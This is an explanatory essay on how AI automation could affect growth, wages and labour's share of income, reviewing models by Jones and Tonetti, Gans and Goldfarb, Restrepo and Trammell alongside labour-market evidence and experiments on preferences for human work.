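Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti apply the same calculation to all cognitive labour, which they take to be half of labour income and so a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by only about 19 per cent.

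The 19 per cent gain depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and with 0.75 output more than triples. The formula also assumes that the output of every other task stays fixed, so the former office workers contribute nothing elsewhere. In the two-task example, moving the displaced worker to the human task doubles the ceiling on output from 2 to 4. An economy that could retrain its accountants as electricians and nurses would gain far more than 19 per cent, though more slowly.

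Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, expect a massive one-off rise in output even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept AI out of large parts of the economy. Output would still reach a limit, but that limit could be many times higher than today's level.

### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, higher output funds more research, which improves machines. The improved machines then take over more tasks and raise output again. They simulate this loop at two speeds.

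In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, in which machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without any acceleration.

In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In a more recent run, from Jones's May 2026 slides, it reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which could not happen in reality, because the equations leave out land, energy and raw materials. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor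 of the journal that published Jones's essay, lists land and natural resources among the limits that AI will not remove.

At each speed of automation, long-run growth and labour's share of income depend on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a per cent a year, and nearly all income goes to labour. If machines do everything, growth explodes and labour's share falls to zero. In the slower future, these two paths look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in 2060 whether labour's share was heading towards nearly all of income or none.

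### Jobs whose tasks multiply each other

The same logic applies within a single job, where it can make the remaining human work better as well as scarcer. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, a product is only as good as the quality of all its parts multiplied together, so one bad part ruins the rest. According to Conversable Economist, Kremer took the idea partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold.

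In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose someone has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Spending two hours on each gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 2, the worker has 2⅔ hours for each of the other three, and output more than doubles to 2 × 2⅔ × 2⅔ × 2⅔, or about 38. Output would have risen even with a machine slightly less than half as good as the person.

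If machines take three of the four tasks at a quality of 2, the worker can spend all eight hours on the last one. A machine would then need a quality of 8 to match the worker on that task, up from 2 when the worker split the day evenly across all four. The effect is weaker in real work because of diminishing returns, since the eighth hour on a legal argument adds less than the first. Still, automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard part more difficult to automate.

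Gans and Goldfarb show that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because each machine makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, since they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate everything, because the worker's output may be more valuable than ever while the firm needs the worker less.

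### Why adding up exposed tasks misleads

Economists often estimate how exposed a job is to AI by rating each of its tasks and averaging the ratings. In the four-task example, the job would score 25 per cent after the first machine arrived. That score matches the share of work that disappears only if the tasks are independent, as they are for a typist who types four unrelated kinds of document and loses one of them to software. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, these scores overstate how many workers AI will displace.

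A score also doesn't show which tasks software takes over. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to show that the type of task automated can push pay and employment in opposite directions. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, what remains is handling exceptions and solving problems. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while the number of clerks falls. When software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

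The size of the market also matters. Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work on each legal case and lawyers spend as long as before on the rest. Each lawyer can then handle ten times as many cases, so the profession keeps its size only if clients bring ten times as many. If fees fell by 90 per cent, that would require a price elasticity of demand of one. Lawyers might instead spend more time on each case, which would use some of the time saved and improve the service. If demand were less elastic and lawyers did not spend more time on each case, there would be fewer lawyers, though their jobs would be better.

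### Objections to the weak-links forecast

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to decades of fairly slow automation, and critics doubt that it will describe AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to the January draft, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts its forecast on several grounds. Ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, but real inventors would concentrate on the bottleneck, for the same reason that they look for substitutes for expensive services. In the two-task example, an inventor who automated the human task would be competing for 91 per cent of all income.

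Coey also points out that AI may change relationships that the model treats as fixed, such as how much new research builds on old. His examples concern research, but the same doubt applies to the elasticity between tasks, because the studies behind it cover years when replacing a worker usually meant building a machine for one job.

Firms can also rearrange tasks. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model of how firms divide work between people and AI, a small improvement in AI can trigger a sudden reorganisation. Gans describes a hospital that gives its scans to AI and splits the radiologist's old job between a senior clinician, who advises other doctors, and a specialist, who monitors the software. If radiologists are scarce, the hospital can reserve them for the work that needs them, so its output depends less on how many it has.

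Jones and Tonetti answer part of this. In their model, the elasticity of 0.3 applies only while the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same. Once firms can hand more tasks to machines, capital replaces labour more easily than an elasticity of 0.3 implies. Their March draft, dated 18 days after Coey's post, also added the faster future modelled on computers, in which growth explodes. Jones answers people who expect the last tasks to be automated quickly by pointing to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles sponsored by the US government. None of this addresses Coey's point about inventors, because the model fixes in advance which tasks are hardest for machines, so a high price for human work at those tasks does not bring forward the research that would automate them.

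The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes its dates. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for several more decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. The blogger expects AI and general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. From then on, the elasticity would have little bearing on human work, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

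The forecast of robots by 2030 rests mostly on extending trends in cognitive benchmarks to physical work, and the long wait for driverless cars is a reason to doubt it. The blogger's case is stronger for work on a computer. According to Jones's own slides, one of Anthropic's models outscored every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. If cognitive tasks are automated much sooner than physical ones, most of the remaining bottlenecks will be in physical work and in the parts of office work where someone has to decide what is wanted or judge whether the result is right.

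Bayesian Investor also concedes that dementia care and sport might stay human permanently, since the economy can expand without them. This is a serious problem for any argument that treats every surviving human job as a weak link, because a shortage of footballers, for example, doesn't slow car production.

### A test for a bottleneck

Two questions, put to a particular role and a particular product, decide whether the role is a bottleneck.

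1. If people did half as much of this work, would output fall by nearly half, however much the machines produced?
2. Is there no machine that could do the work well enough for less than the person costs, or does something such as a law keep firms from using one?

The role is a bottleneck only if both answers are yes. The two-task example shows how to answer the first question. With M at 10, halving the human work cuts output by 48 per cent when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but by only 14 per cent when it is 2. The answer depends on the product, so the product has to be named. Footballers, for example, are a bottleneck for football but not for the economy. The economist Pascual Restrepo uses the term "supplementary" for work that the rest of the economy can grow without, and pay for this work follows different rules from pay for bottleneck work.

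Drivers pass the first question because half as much driving means half as many rides, but they fail the second wherever driverless taxis are cheap and legal. Radiologists pass both questions for advising other doctors, but may soon fail both for reading routine scans. Asking the questions about each part of a job separately avoids averaging parts that have different answers.

Work at a bottleneck is not always well paid. Pay also depends on how many other people could learn the work and on whether buyers accept a higher price or go without, which is why the displaced worker in the two-task example mattered. If a role's share of a firm's total costs keeps rising as the machines around it get cheaper, the role is probably a bottleneck, and the people trying to automate it have probably noticed too.

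Where a firm can't use AI output until it has been checked, checking can limit how much the firm produces. Whether humans have to do the checking depends on how well AI can do it.

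## What the remaining human work pays

A job can remain human work for decades and still pay badly. In Baumol's example, musicians' wages rose only because other employers competed for them. If AI takes over office work, employers' competition for workers weakens, and former office workers may seek the remaining human jobs. Pay in those jobs could then fall even as the economy became far more productive.

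### A town with two jobs

Suppose a town has 400 office workers and 200 music teachers. Everyone earns £100 a day and anyone can do either job. The town spends £20,000 a day on lessons, so a teacher's pay is that sum divided by the number of teachers.

Software then doubles what each office worker can do. Firms still want more staff and raise office pay to £200. Teachers leave for office jobs until teaching pays as much, which is Baumol's mechanism.

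In another version of the story, the software does all the office work. The 400 office workers become teachers, so 600 teachers share whatever the town spends on lessons.

| | Teachers | Spending on lessons per day | Teacher's daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | £20,000 | £100 |
| Office pay doubles, spending on lessons stays the same | 100 | £20,000 | £200 |
| Office pay doubles, spending on lessons doubles | 200 | £40,000 | £200 |
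| Office jobs vanish, spending on lessons stays the same | 600 | £20,000 | £33 |
| Office jobs vanish, spending on lessons doubles | 600 | £40,000 | £67 |
| Office jobs vanish, spending on lessons triples | 600 | £60,000 | £100 |
| Office jobs vanish, spending doubles, but newcomers can't teach | 200 | £40,000 | £200 |

Office firms save the £40,000 a day they used to pay in wages, and teachers' pay stays at £100 only if the town spends all of that saving on lessons. Some of the money will go on other things, including more software, so pay will probably fall unless people want much more human work as they get richer. The exception is the last row, where the newcomers can't teach because they lack the skill or a licence. In that case, the existing teachers gain from every extra pound spent on lessons and the former office workers get nothing.

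Lessons can become relatively expensive even while teachers get poorer. If a day of lessons and a day of office work both cost £100 at first, and lessons then fall to £33 while software does the office work for £5, lessons cost almost seven times as much as office work. The teacher's £33 buys far more office work than £100 once did, but it may not cover the rent.

### Work that people or compute can do

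Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where pay would settle once AI could do every kind of work. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, people, compute or both can supply each kind of work:

work done = hours of labour + compute / α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. It is infinite for work that machines can't do. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as α being finite for every kind of work. He assumes that this eventually happens and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. He treats physical work the same way by counting energy as part of compute. For work such as therapy, he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, so α is very high but finite.

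Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the quantity of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, does too. His examples include energy, food, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the quantity and price of that work both stay within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too.

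His main result is that compute eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it too. The two-task example from the previous section shows why. A machine did one task, a person did the other, and the elasticity between the tasks was 0.5. By the time the machine's output reached 10, the person's earnings had risen from 0.5 to 1.65. Now suppose compute can also do the person's task, but needs 100 units to match the person, while each unit of the machine's own task takes only one.

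With fewer than 10 units of compute, an extra unit adds more output on the machine's own task than on the human task. Beyond 10, human work is so scarce relative to machine work that it is worth using some compute on the human task, even though this takes 100 times as much compute per unit of work. From then on, the work done on both tasks grows together.

| Units of compute | Output | Worker's pay | Labour's share of income |
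|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.65 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 1.65 | 1% |

If compute could never do the human task, output would stop at 2 and the worker would end up with nearly all of it. Once compute can do the task, output can grow without limit and the worker's pay stops rising.

Restrepo argues that the trade-theory case for AI and people each specialising in what they do relatively best breaks down when one trading partner is enormous. A very large country that trades with a tiny one makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price. Similarly, an AI sector that left one bottleneck to people would accumulate every other input while that one stayed fixed.

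### The compute-equivalent wage

The worker's pay stops at 1.65 because that is what 100 units of compute are worth. Restrepo's general formula for pay is

wage = A × compute needed to do the worker's job

where A is the extra output that one more unit of compute produces. This is the compute-equivalent wage. People end up doing whichever of their tasks would take a machine the most compute, because that is where they save the most. Supplementary work that stays entirely human pays less than the cap. If it paid more, someone would use compute for it instead.

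Expressing the cap in dollars takes some guesswork. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If computing capacity of 10¹⁵ operations a second rented for $2 an hour, matching a brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. If the rent fell by 90%, it would cost between $2 and $200.

The cap could be far lower, because a machine rarely needs to match a whole brain. If a report takes a person an hour and an AI system running on $2-an-hour capacity can finish it in six minutes, an employer would pay the person at most 20 cents for that hour. The cap rises if the system is unreliable and has to try many times. It can also be well above what a worker earns today, in which case it has no effect yet.

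The price of compute matters as much as the amount a job needs, and it doesn't always fall. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell said the value of computation had long been halving every 18 months. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, now rents for more than it did three years ago, because better models make the chip more useful. Higher rents raise the cap on wages, while better algorithms lower it by reducing the compute a job needs. In the two-task example, if researchers cut the requirement from 100 units to 25, the worker's pay falls from 1.65 to 1.39. At one unit it is back to 0.5, and at a quarter of a unit it is 0.22.

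### Higher total pay, smaller share

Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group can't earn less in his AGI economy than they did before it. If a small group of workers left for a zone without AI and made everything the old way, they would produce as much per head as people did before AGI. A competitive economy arranges work so that no such move could raise total output, so the group must add at least that much where it is. Since competitive firms pay people what they add, total wages are at least as high as before.

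The proof covers total wages, not each worker's, so some people could lose a great deal. It also compares that total with wages in an economy with no compute, which would be much lower than today's.

Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because pay stays fixed while output grows with compute. Eight billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, at least 80,000 times Restrepo's figure of 10²¹ for all of today's computers. If computers reached 10³⁰ operations a second, people would supply less than 1 per cent of the total, and labour's share of income could be no higher than that. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. His title comes from his conclusion that "we would not be missed" in the AGI economy, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

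Pay could reach the compute-equivalent wage gradually or suddenly. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for a technical breakthrough, people who do the last unautomated tasks may earn a large premium until the breakthrough comes, when their pay drops at once to the compute-equivalent wage.

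### Doubts about the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, accept much of his reasoning about growth but think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Their most important objection is to his starting point, because today's economy is already partly automated and workers with scarce skills earn more as a result. Full automation could cut those workers' pay, as in the two-task example, where a worker's wage falls back from 1.65 to 0.5 or below as the machines need less compute.

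They also question the assumption that doubling labour and compute doubles output, since a shortage of something else, such as rare earth minerals, could still hold back growth. Restrepo admits that his proof fails if AI companies and workers compete for other scarce resources, since the people in the zone without AI would need land and energy too. He answers that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that AI would help to expand the supply of both resources. Workers who rent might still not benefit, because they receive no income from land.

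Restrepo also assumes that employers pay workers the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to change how society divides its income.

They doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as it has. Annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Some work needs enormous amounts of compute, and their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best AI then scored 16 per cent. The best scores have risen steeply since then, so the example is out of date.

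Their point about cost has held up better. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper than automation in some of them for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year. If compute gets cheaper slowly, the cap on wages will stay too high to matter for a long time. They also argue that in some work, such as sport, customers are paying for the human being, so compute can't replace people and Restrepo's cap may not apply.

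### Which tasks the machine takes

Automation changes who can do the remaining parts of a job long before compute can do the whole job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom did routine work that computers later took over. Over four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their numbers fell 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 per cent while their numbers rose 175 per cent.

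Software left accounting clerks with the harder part of bookkeeping. Scanners and inventory systems took over the skilled parts of the stock clerk's job, tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could learn. In both cases pay depended on how many people were qualified to do the remaining work.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert when its description used more specialised vocabulary. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, its wages rose 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay.

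The same AI tool can raise pay for some members of a profession and lower it for others. AI that writes routine code relieves senior software engineers of their simplest work, so Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' pay to rise. Writing that code was the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so they expect juniors' pay to fall, and think employment may grow as people without deep technical skill enter the field. They think reliable AI diagnosis might lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, provided the law let the nurses use it.

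So far the prediction about juniors looks wrong. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers and found that firms have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, while base pay has hardly changed. It looks more like these jobs are losing tasks than opening up to less skilled people. Pay may still fall, since employers are generally slower to cut wages than to stop hiring.

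The framework is useful for any role that people keep. If AI takes the routine part of a safety inspector's job and leaves the difficult judgements, the role will probably pay well and be hard to fill. The job will pay less if AI makes the judgements and the inspector only clicks "approve", because almost anyone could do that.

### How far displaced workers can move

The town's teachers lost two-thirds of their pay because every office worker could become a teacher. Real workers move between occupations much less freely. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) uses German records of people changing occupation to estimate how freely workers move. If many workers move between two occupations in ordinary times, a pay rise in one should draw many workers from the other.

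They checked the method against German pay and employment from 1985 to 2010, then projected the effects of automation after 2022. Higher pay draws few new workers into health care and education, because these jobs need qualifications, long training and often a sense of vocation. As demand shifts towards these jobs, the people already in them should earn more. Building trades and IT can draw workers from many other jobs, so they should mainly add workers rather than raise pay. *Automation will continue to displace workers* (2026), their plain-language summary, explains that displaced factory workers have few other jobs to move to because automation hits similar jobs at the same time.

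On this evidence, doctors and teachers are closer to the last row of the town's table than to the rows where pay collapses. But the projections only compare occupations with one another. Böhm and colleagues scaled the effects of automation to average zero, so their results could not show a general fall in pay. They also relied on the German employment agency's 2023 ratings of which tasks machines could replace, and AI has improved a great deal since. Low-paid care work has a different problem, since employers can be short of staff and still lack the money to raise pay.

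American estimates also suggest that high barriers to entry protect many growing jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million workers will need new occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Only one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential.

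The best historical evidence on displaced workers comes from the American telephone network. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent in cities that switched. These jobs had made up about 2 per cent of employment for that group, yet young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to find work as before. Typing, secretarial and restaurant jobs grew enough to employ them, at similar or slightly lower pay.

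Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had kept the old system. Women who still had jobs had moved to occupations paying about 5 per cent less, while those in the other cities had moved to occupations paying 8 per cent more. Feigenbaum and Gross measured typical pay in each occupation, because the census did not record individual earnings until 1940.

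Alex Imas, who works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he considers a slow drift into worse-paid work one of the worst scenarios for AI. A sudden jump in unemployment would force governments to act, but a gradual fall in pay might not. The telephone case may also be relatively mild, because only one occupation disappeared and office work was growing quickly enough to take in the next generation. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation did more harm in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer other jobs were available. If AI shrinks many kinds of office work at once, young people will have to find other work to take the place of jobs like typing.

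### Pay and jobs in 2026

Evidence from 2026 shows some young workers moving into the jobs that AI can't do, but no fall in pay in those jobs. If displaced workers were already crowding into them, employment there would be rising and pay falling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted American occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 per cent in the three least exposed groups and fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment held up. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap among young workers. Part of it predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

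*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure, with the largest losses among low earners. It detected no effect on employment. This does not fit well with the idea that newcomers are pushing pay down in the safer jobs. The rush to build data centres may explain part of the gap, since it has raised pay for electricians and construction workers, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). If so, AI investment is holding up pay in those trades for as long as the building lasts.

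By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the fund manager Vanguard in which the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI had faster growth in both jobs and real wages than the rest of the labour market. The two firms measured exposure differently and covered different periods, and neither result is conclusive.

In Britain, employment in the jobs least exposed to AI was 2 to 4 per cent lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2021, according to Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* Almost all of the fall was in building, machine operation, warehousing and delivery, while employment in care work, cafés and waiting tables grew. Serôdio blames planning rules and high costs, including the price of industrial electricity, more than AI. Housing starts in London fell from 21,700 in 2022–23 to 4,200 two years later. Bricklaying is hard to automate, but that has not protected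 bricklayers' jobs, because builders have been starting fewer homes.

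## Work where customers want a person

In the town with two jobs, music teachers kept their pay only if residents spent all their savings from automation on more lessons. Whether people would spend that much depends partly on why they want a human teacher. Some doubt that a machine can teach well, while others would want a person even if the machine taught just as well.

Doubts about AI's competence weaken as it improves. A patient who refuses a robot surgeon because robots make mistakes will probably change her mind once they make fewer than human surgeons. But customers who value having a person do the work may still want one however good AI gets. A family that wants a priest at a funeral isn't worried that a machine would get the words wrong. Phil Trammell calls a good or service "human-intrinsic" if it loses value for the buyer when no person provides it.

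It is often hard to tell why customers want a person, even for the customers themselves. Parents who reject a robot nanny may fear an accident or think that people should raise children. A better safety record would reduce only the fear of an accident.

### The relational sector

Alex Imas expects AI to expand what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy that sells human-intrinsic goods and services. His argument in *What will be scarce?* begins with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the rest of their money on manufactured goods and later on services. Comin and colleagues found that rising incomes drove most of that shift. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will again have money left over, and Imas thinks they will spend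 much of it on things whose value depends on who provides them.

Cost disease adds to this effect. Imas welcomes the high spending on human services that usually worried Baumol's readers, because it would keep people in work.

Imas's evidence comes partly from what rich households buy. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. This is one company's account of its own decision, and the ceramic cups and better seats don't involve a person.

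Imas thinks people won't tire of human services as they did of extra food, because part of what they want is to have something that others can't. In an experiment, he and the economist Kristof Madarász told people that a random group would not be allowed to buy a product, and the others' willingness to pay roughly doubled. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about quality because the exclusion was random. They also found that a seller could earn more by barring some bidders from an auction at random than by inviting extra ones (Imas and Madarász, *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, 2024).

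Exclusivity doesn't require a human maker, since a shop can also refuse to sell a machine-made handbag to some customers. To connect exclusivity with human work, Imas needed evidence that people see machine-made things as less exclusive.

### The art-print experiments

Imas and Graelin Mandel looked for that evidence by asking people to bid for art prints. Imas told Patel that the bidders spent real money and that each group received one description. The descriptions differed on whether a person or AI had made the print and whether it was the only copy or one of 500.

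A human-made print was worth 44 per cent more as the only copy than as one of 500, while an AI-made print was worth 21 per cent more. Imas and Mandel concluded that AI involvement makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies exist. In the interview, though, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print, which contradicts the 21 per cent in his essay. Human-made prints gained more from scarcity by either account, but it is unclear whether AI-made prints gained about half as much or nothing.

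Imas attributes the result in the essay to buyers' pleasure in owning what others can't have, and in the interview to their feeling of connection with the artist, which weakens when 499 other people own the same print. The experiment can't separate these explanations because a single copy offers both, but they favour different workers. The pleasure of exclusion would help tailors and chefs who serve the rich, while a wish for connection could also help primary-school teachers and nurses.

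Each hour with a therapist is one of a kind, like a print with only one copy, which favours Imas's argument, though the experiment tested an object and not a service. The human-made prints lost much of their value when there were 500 copies, so a human maker may add little to the price of things that sell in large numbers, such as paperback novels or stock illustrations.

Photography gives a historical comparison. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas recalls that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods after 1839 because clients switched to cheap photographs. Painters then turned to what a camera couldn't do, and he believes that more people now earn a living from art than ever before. That recovery took generations, too late to help portrait painters who lost their clients in the 1850s.

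### Jobs that Americans would keep from machines

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They tried to separate doubts about AI's competence from objections in principle to its use. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

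People supported automating 30 per cent of occupations, and 58 per cent when asked to imagine that AI was better and cheaper, so most of the resistance was to poor performance. They were willing to hand over the work of clerks, transport planners and data-entry workers, among others. Even with the imagined improvement, they still regarded automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists as morally wrong. According to Search Engine Journal, people firmly refused automation in only about 12 per cent of occupations.

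*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the study's abstract, reports 23,570 ratings in total. That is about 25 per occupation, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the position of any single job.

People also object to AI in work that has little to do with warmth. Friis and Riley list fraud examiner among the jobs that AI is becoming able to do but people want humans to keep doing. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports an average acceptability rating of 2.73 for AI making hiring decisions without human review, lower than the 3.03 for relying on AI for spiritual guidance. In these cases, people are probably less worried about losing a close relationship than about a machine judging them with nobody answerable for the result.

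Principled objections to AI can be hard to change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial.

These are opinions about what society should allow. Someone can object to replacing therapists and still ask a chatbot for advice at night, when no therapist is available. Friis and Riley's results are therefore better evidence of which laws voters would support than of what customers would pay.

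### Ratings and money

Researchers have tested preferences for human work most thoroughly in art and writing, usually by showing people the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews these experiments. An AI label lowered people's ratings of a painting's beauty, profundity and worth, even when they said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Similar effects appeared for music and the credibility of news headlines. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found that readers rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped write it.

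The main finding of *Beauty Is Human* is that when people love unlabelled AI art, they think a person made it. A seller who passes off machine work as human can therefore collect the extra value buyers place on human work, and buyers who care will need some way to check. Customers can see that a hairdresser is human, but not whether a person wrote an online counsellor's messages.

A lower rating for work labelled as AI-made does not always mean that people will pay less for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work, then offered them the chance to pay, or to do some work, to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it carried the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much for the ending. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*,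 quotes their conclusion that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

Other experiments did find a difference in behaviour. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes one in an office lobby, where passers-by looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. Those who believed AI had made the painting were less likely to give anything. Columbia Business School reports an experiment in which a human-made label raised the value of a picture when people saw it beside pictures labelled as AI work, but not when they saw it alone.

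Part of this variation may come from what the buyer wants from the product. *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, reports six studies in which people preferred human to robot labour more strongly for goods that carry personal meaning than for goods they simply use. Someone who wants to know how a story ends is mostly using it, whereas someone who buys a print for the living room is also choosing how to present themselves.

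These results may not apply to care or advice. A patient choosing between a human therapist and an AI system also weighs privacy, price and a waiting list of several months, so stated and actual preferences could differ more than they do for short stories. The relationship also matters more in therapy than the author's identity does in a short story, so patients could have a stronger preference for a person.

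### How a mild preference could keep labour's share high

Even a weak taste for human services could in principle dominate the economy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows this with a formula for one person's satisfaction, u:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes, and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, so people can live very well without any human services.

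In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds. Suppose this is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services, where K and L are the amounts each person consumes. The number of workers is fixed, so L stays at 1. When K is 1, labour receives about 9 per cent of all spending. When K reaches 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, and labour receives about 99 per cent of spending, although human services provide only about 6 per cent of people's satisfaction.

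In the same example, human services are a luxury. If K is 5 for the average person, someone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys none. As one person's budget grows without limit, the share they spend on human services approaches five-sixths. Standard growth models usually leave out this effect of budget size.

### Why Trammell expects labour's share to fall

Despite this example, Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend everything else on singers. But singers' share of income is still close to zero, because people can now buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

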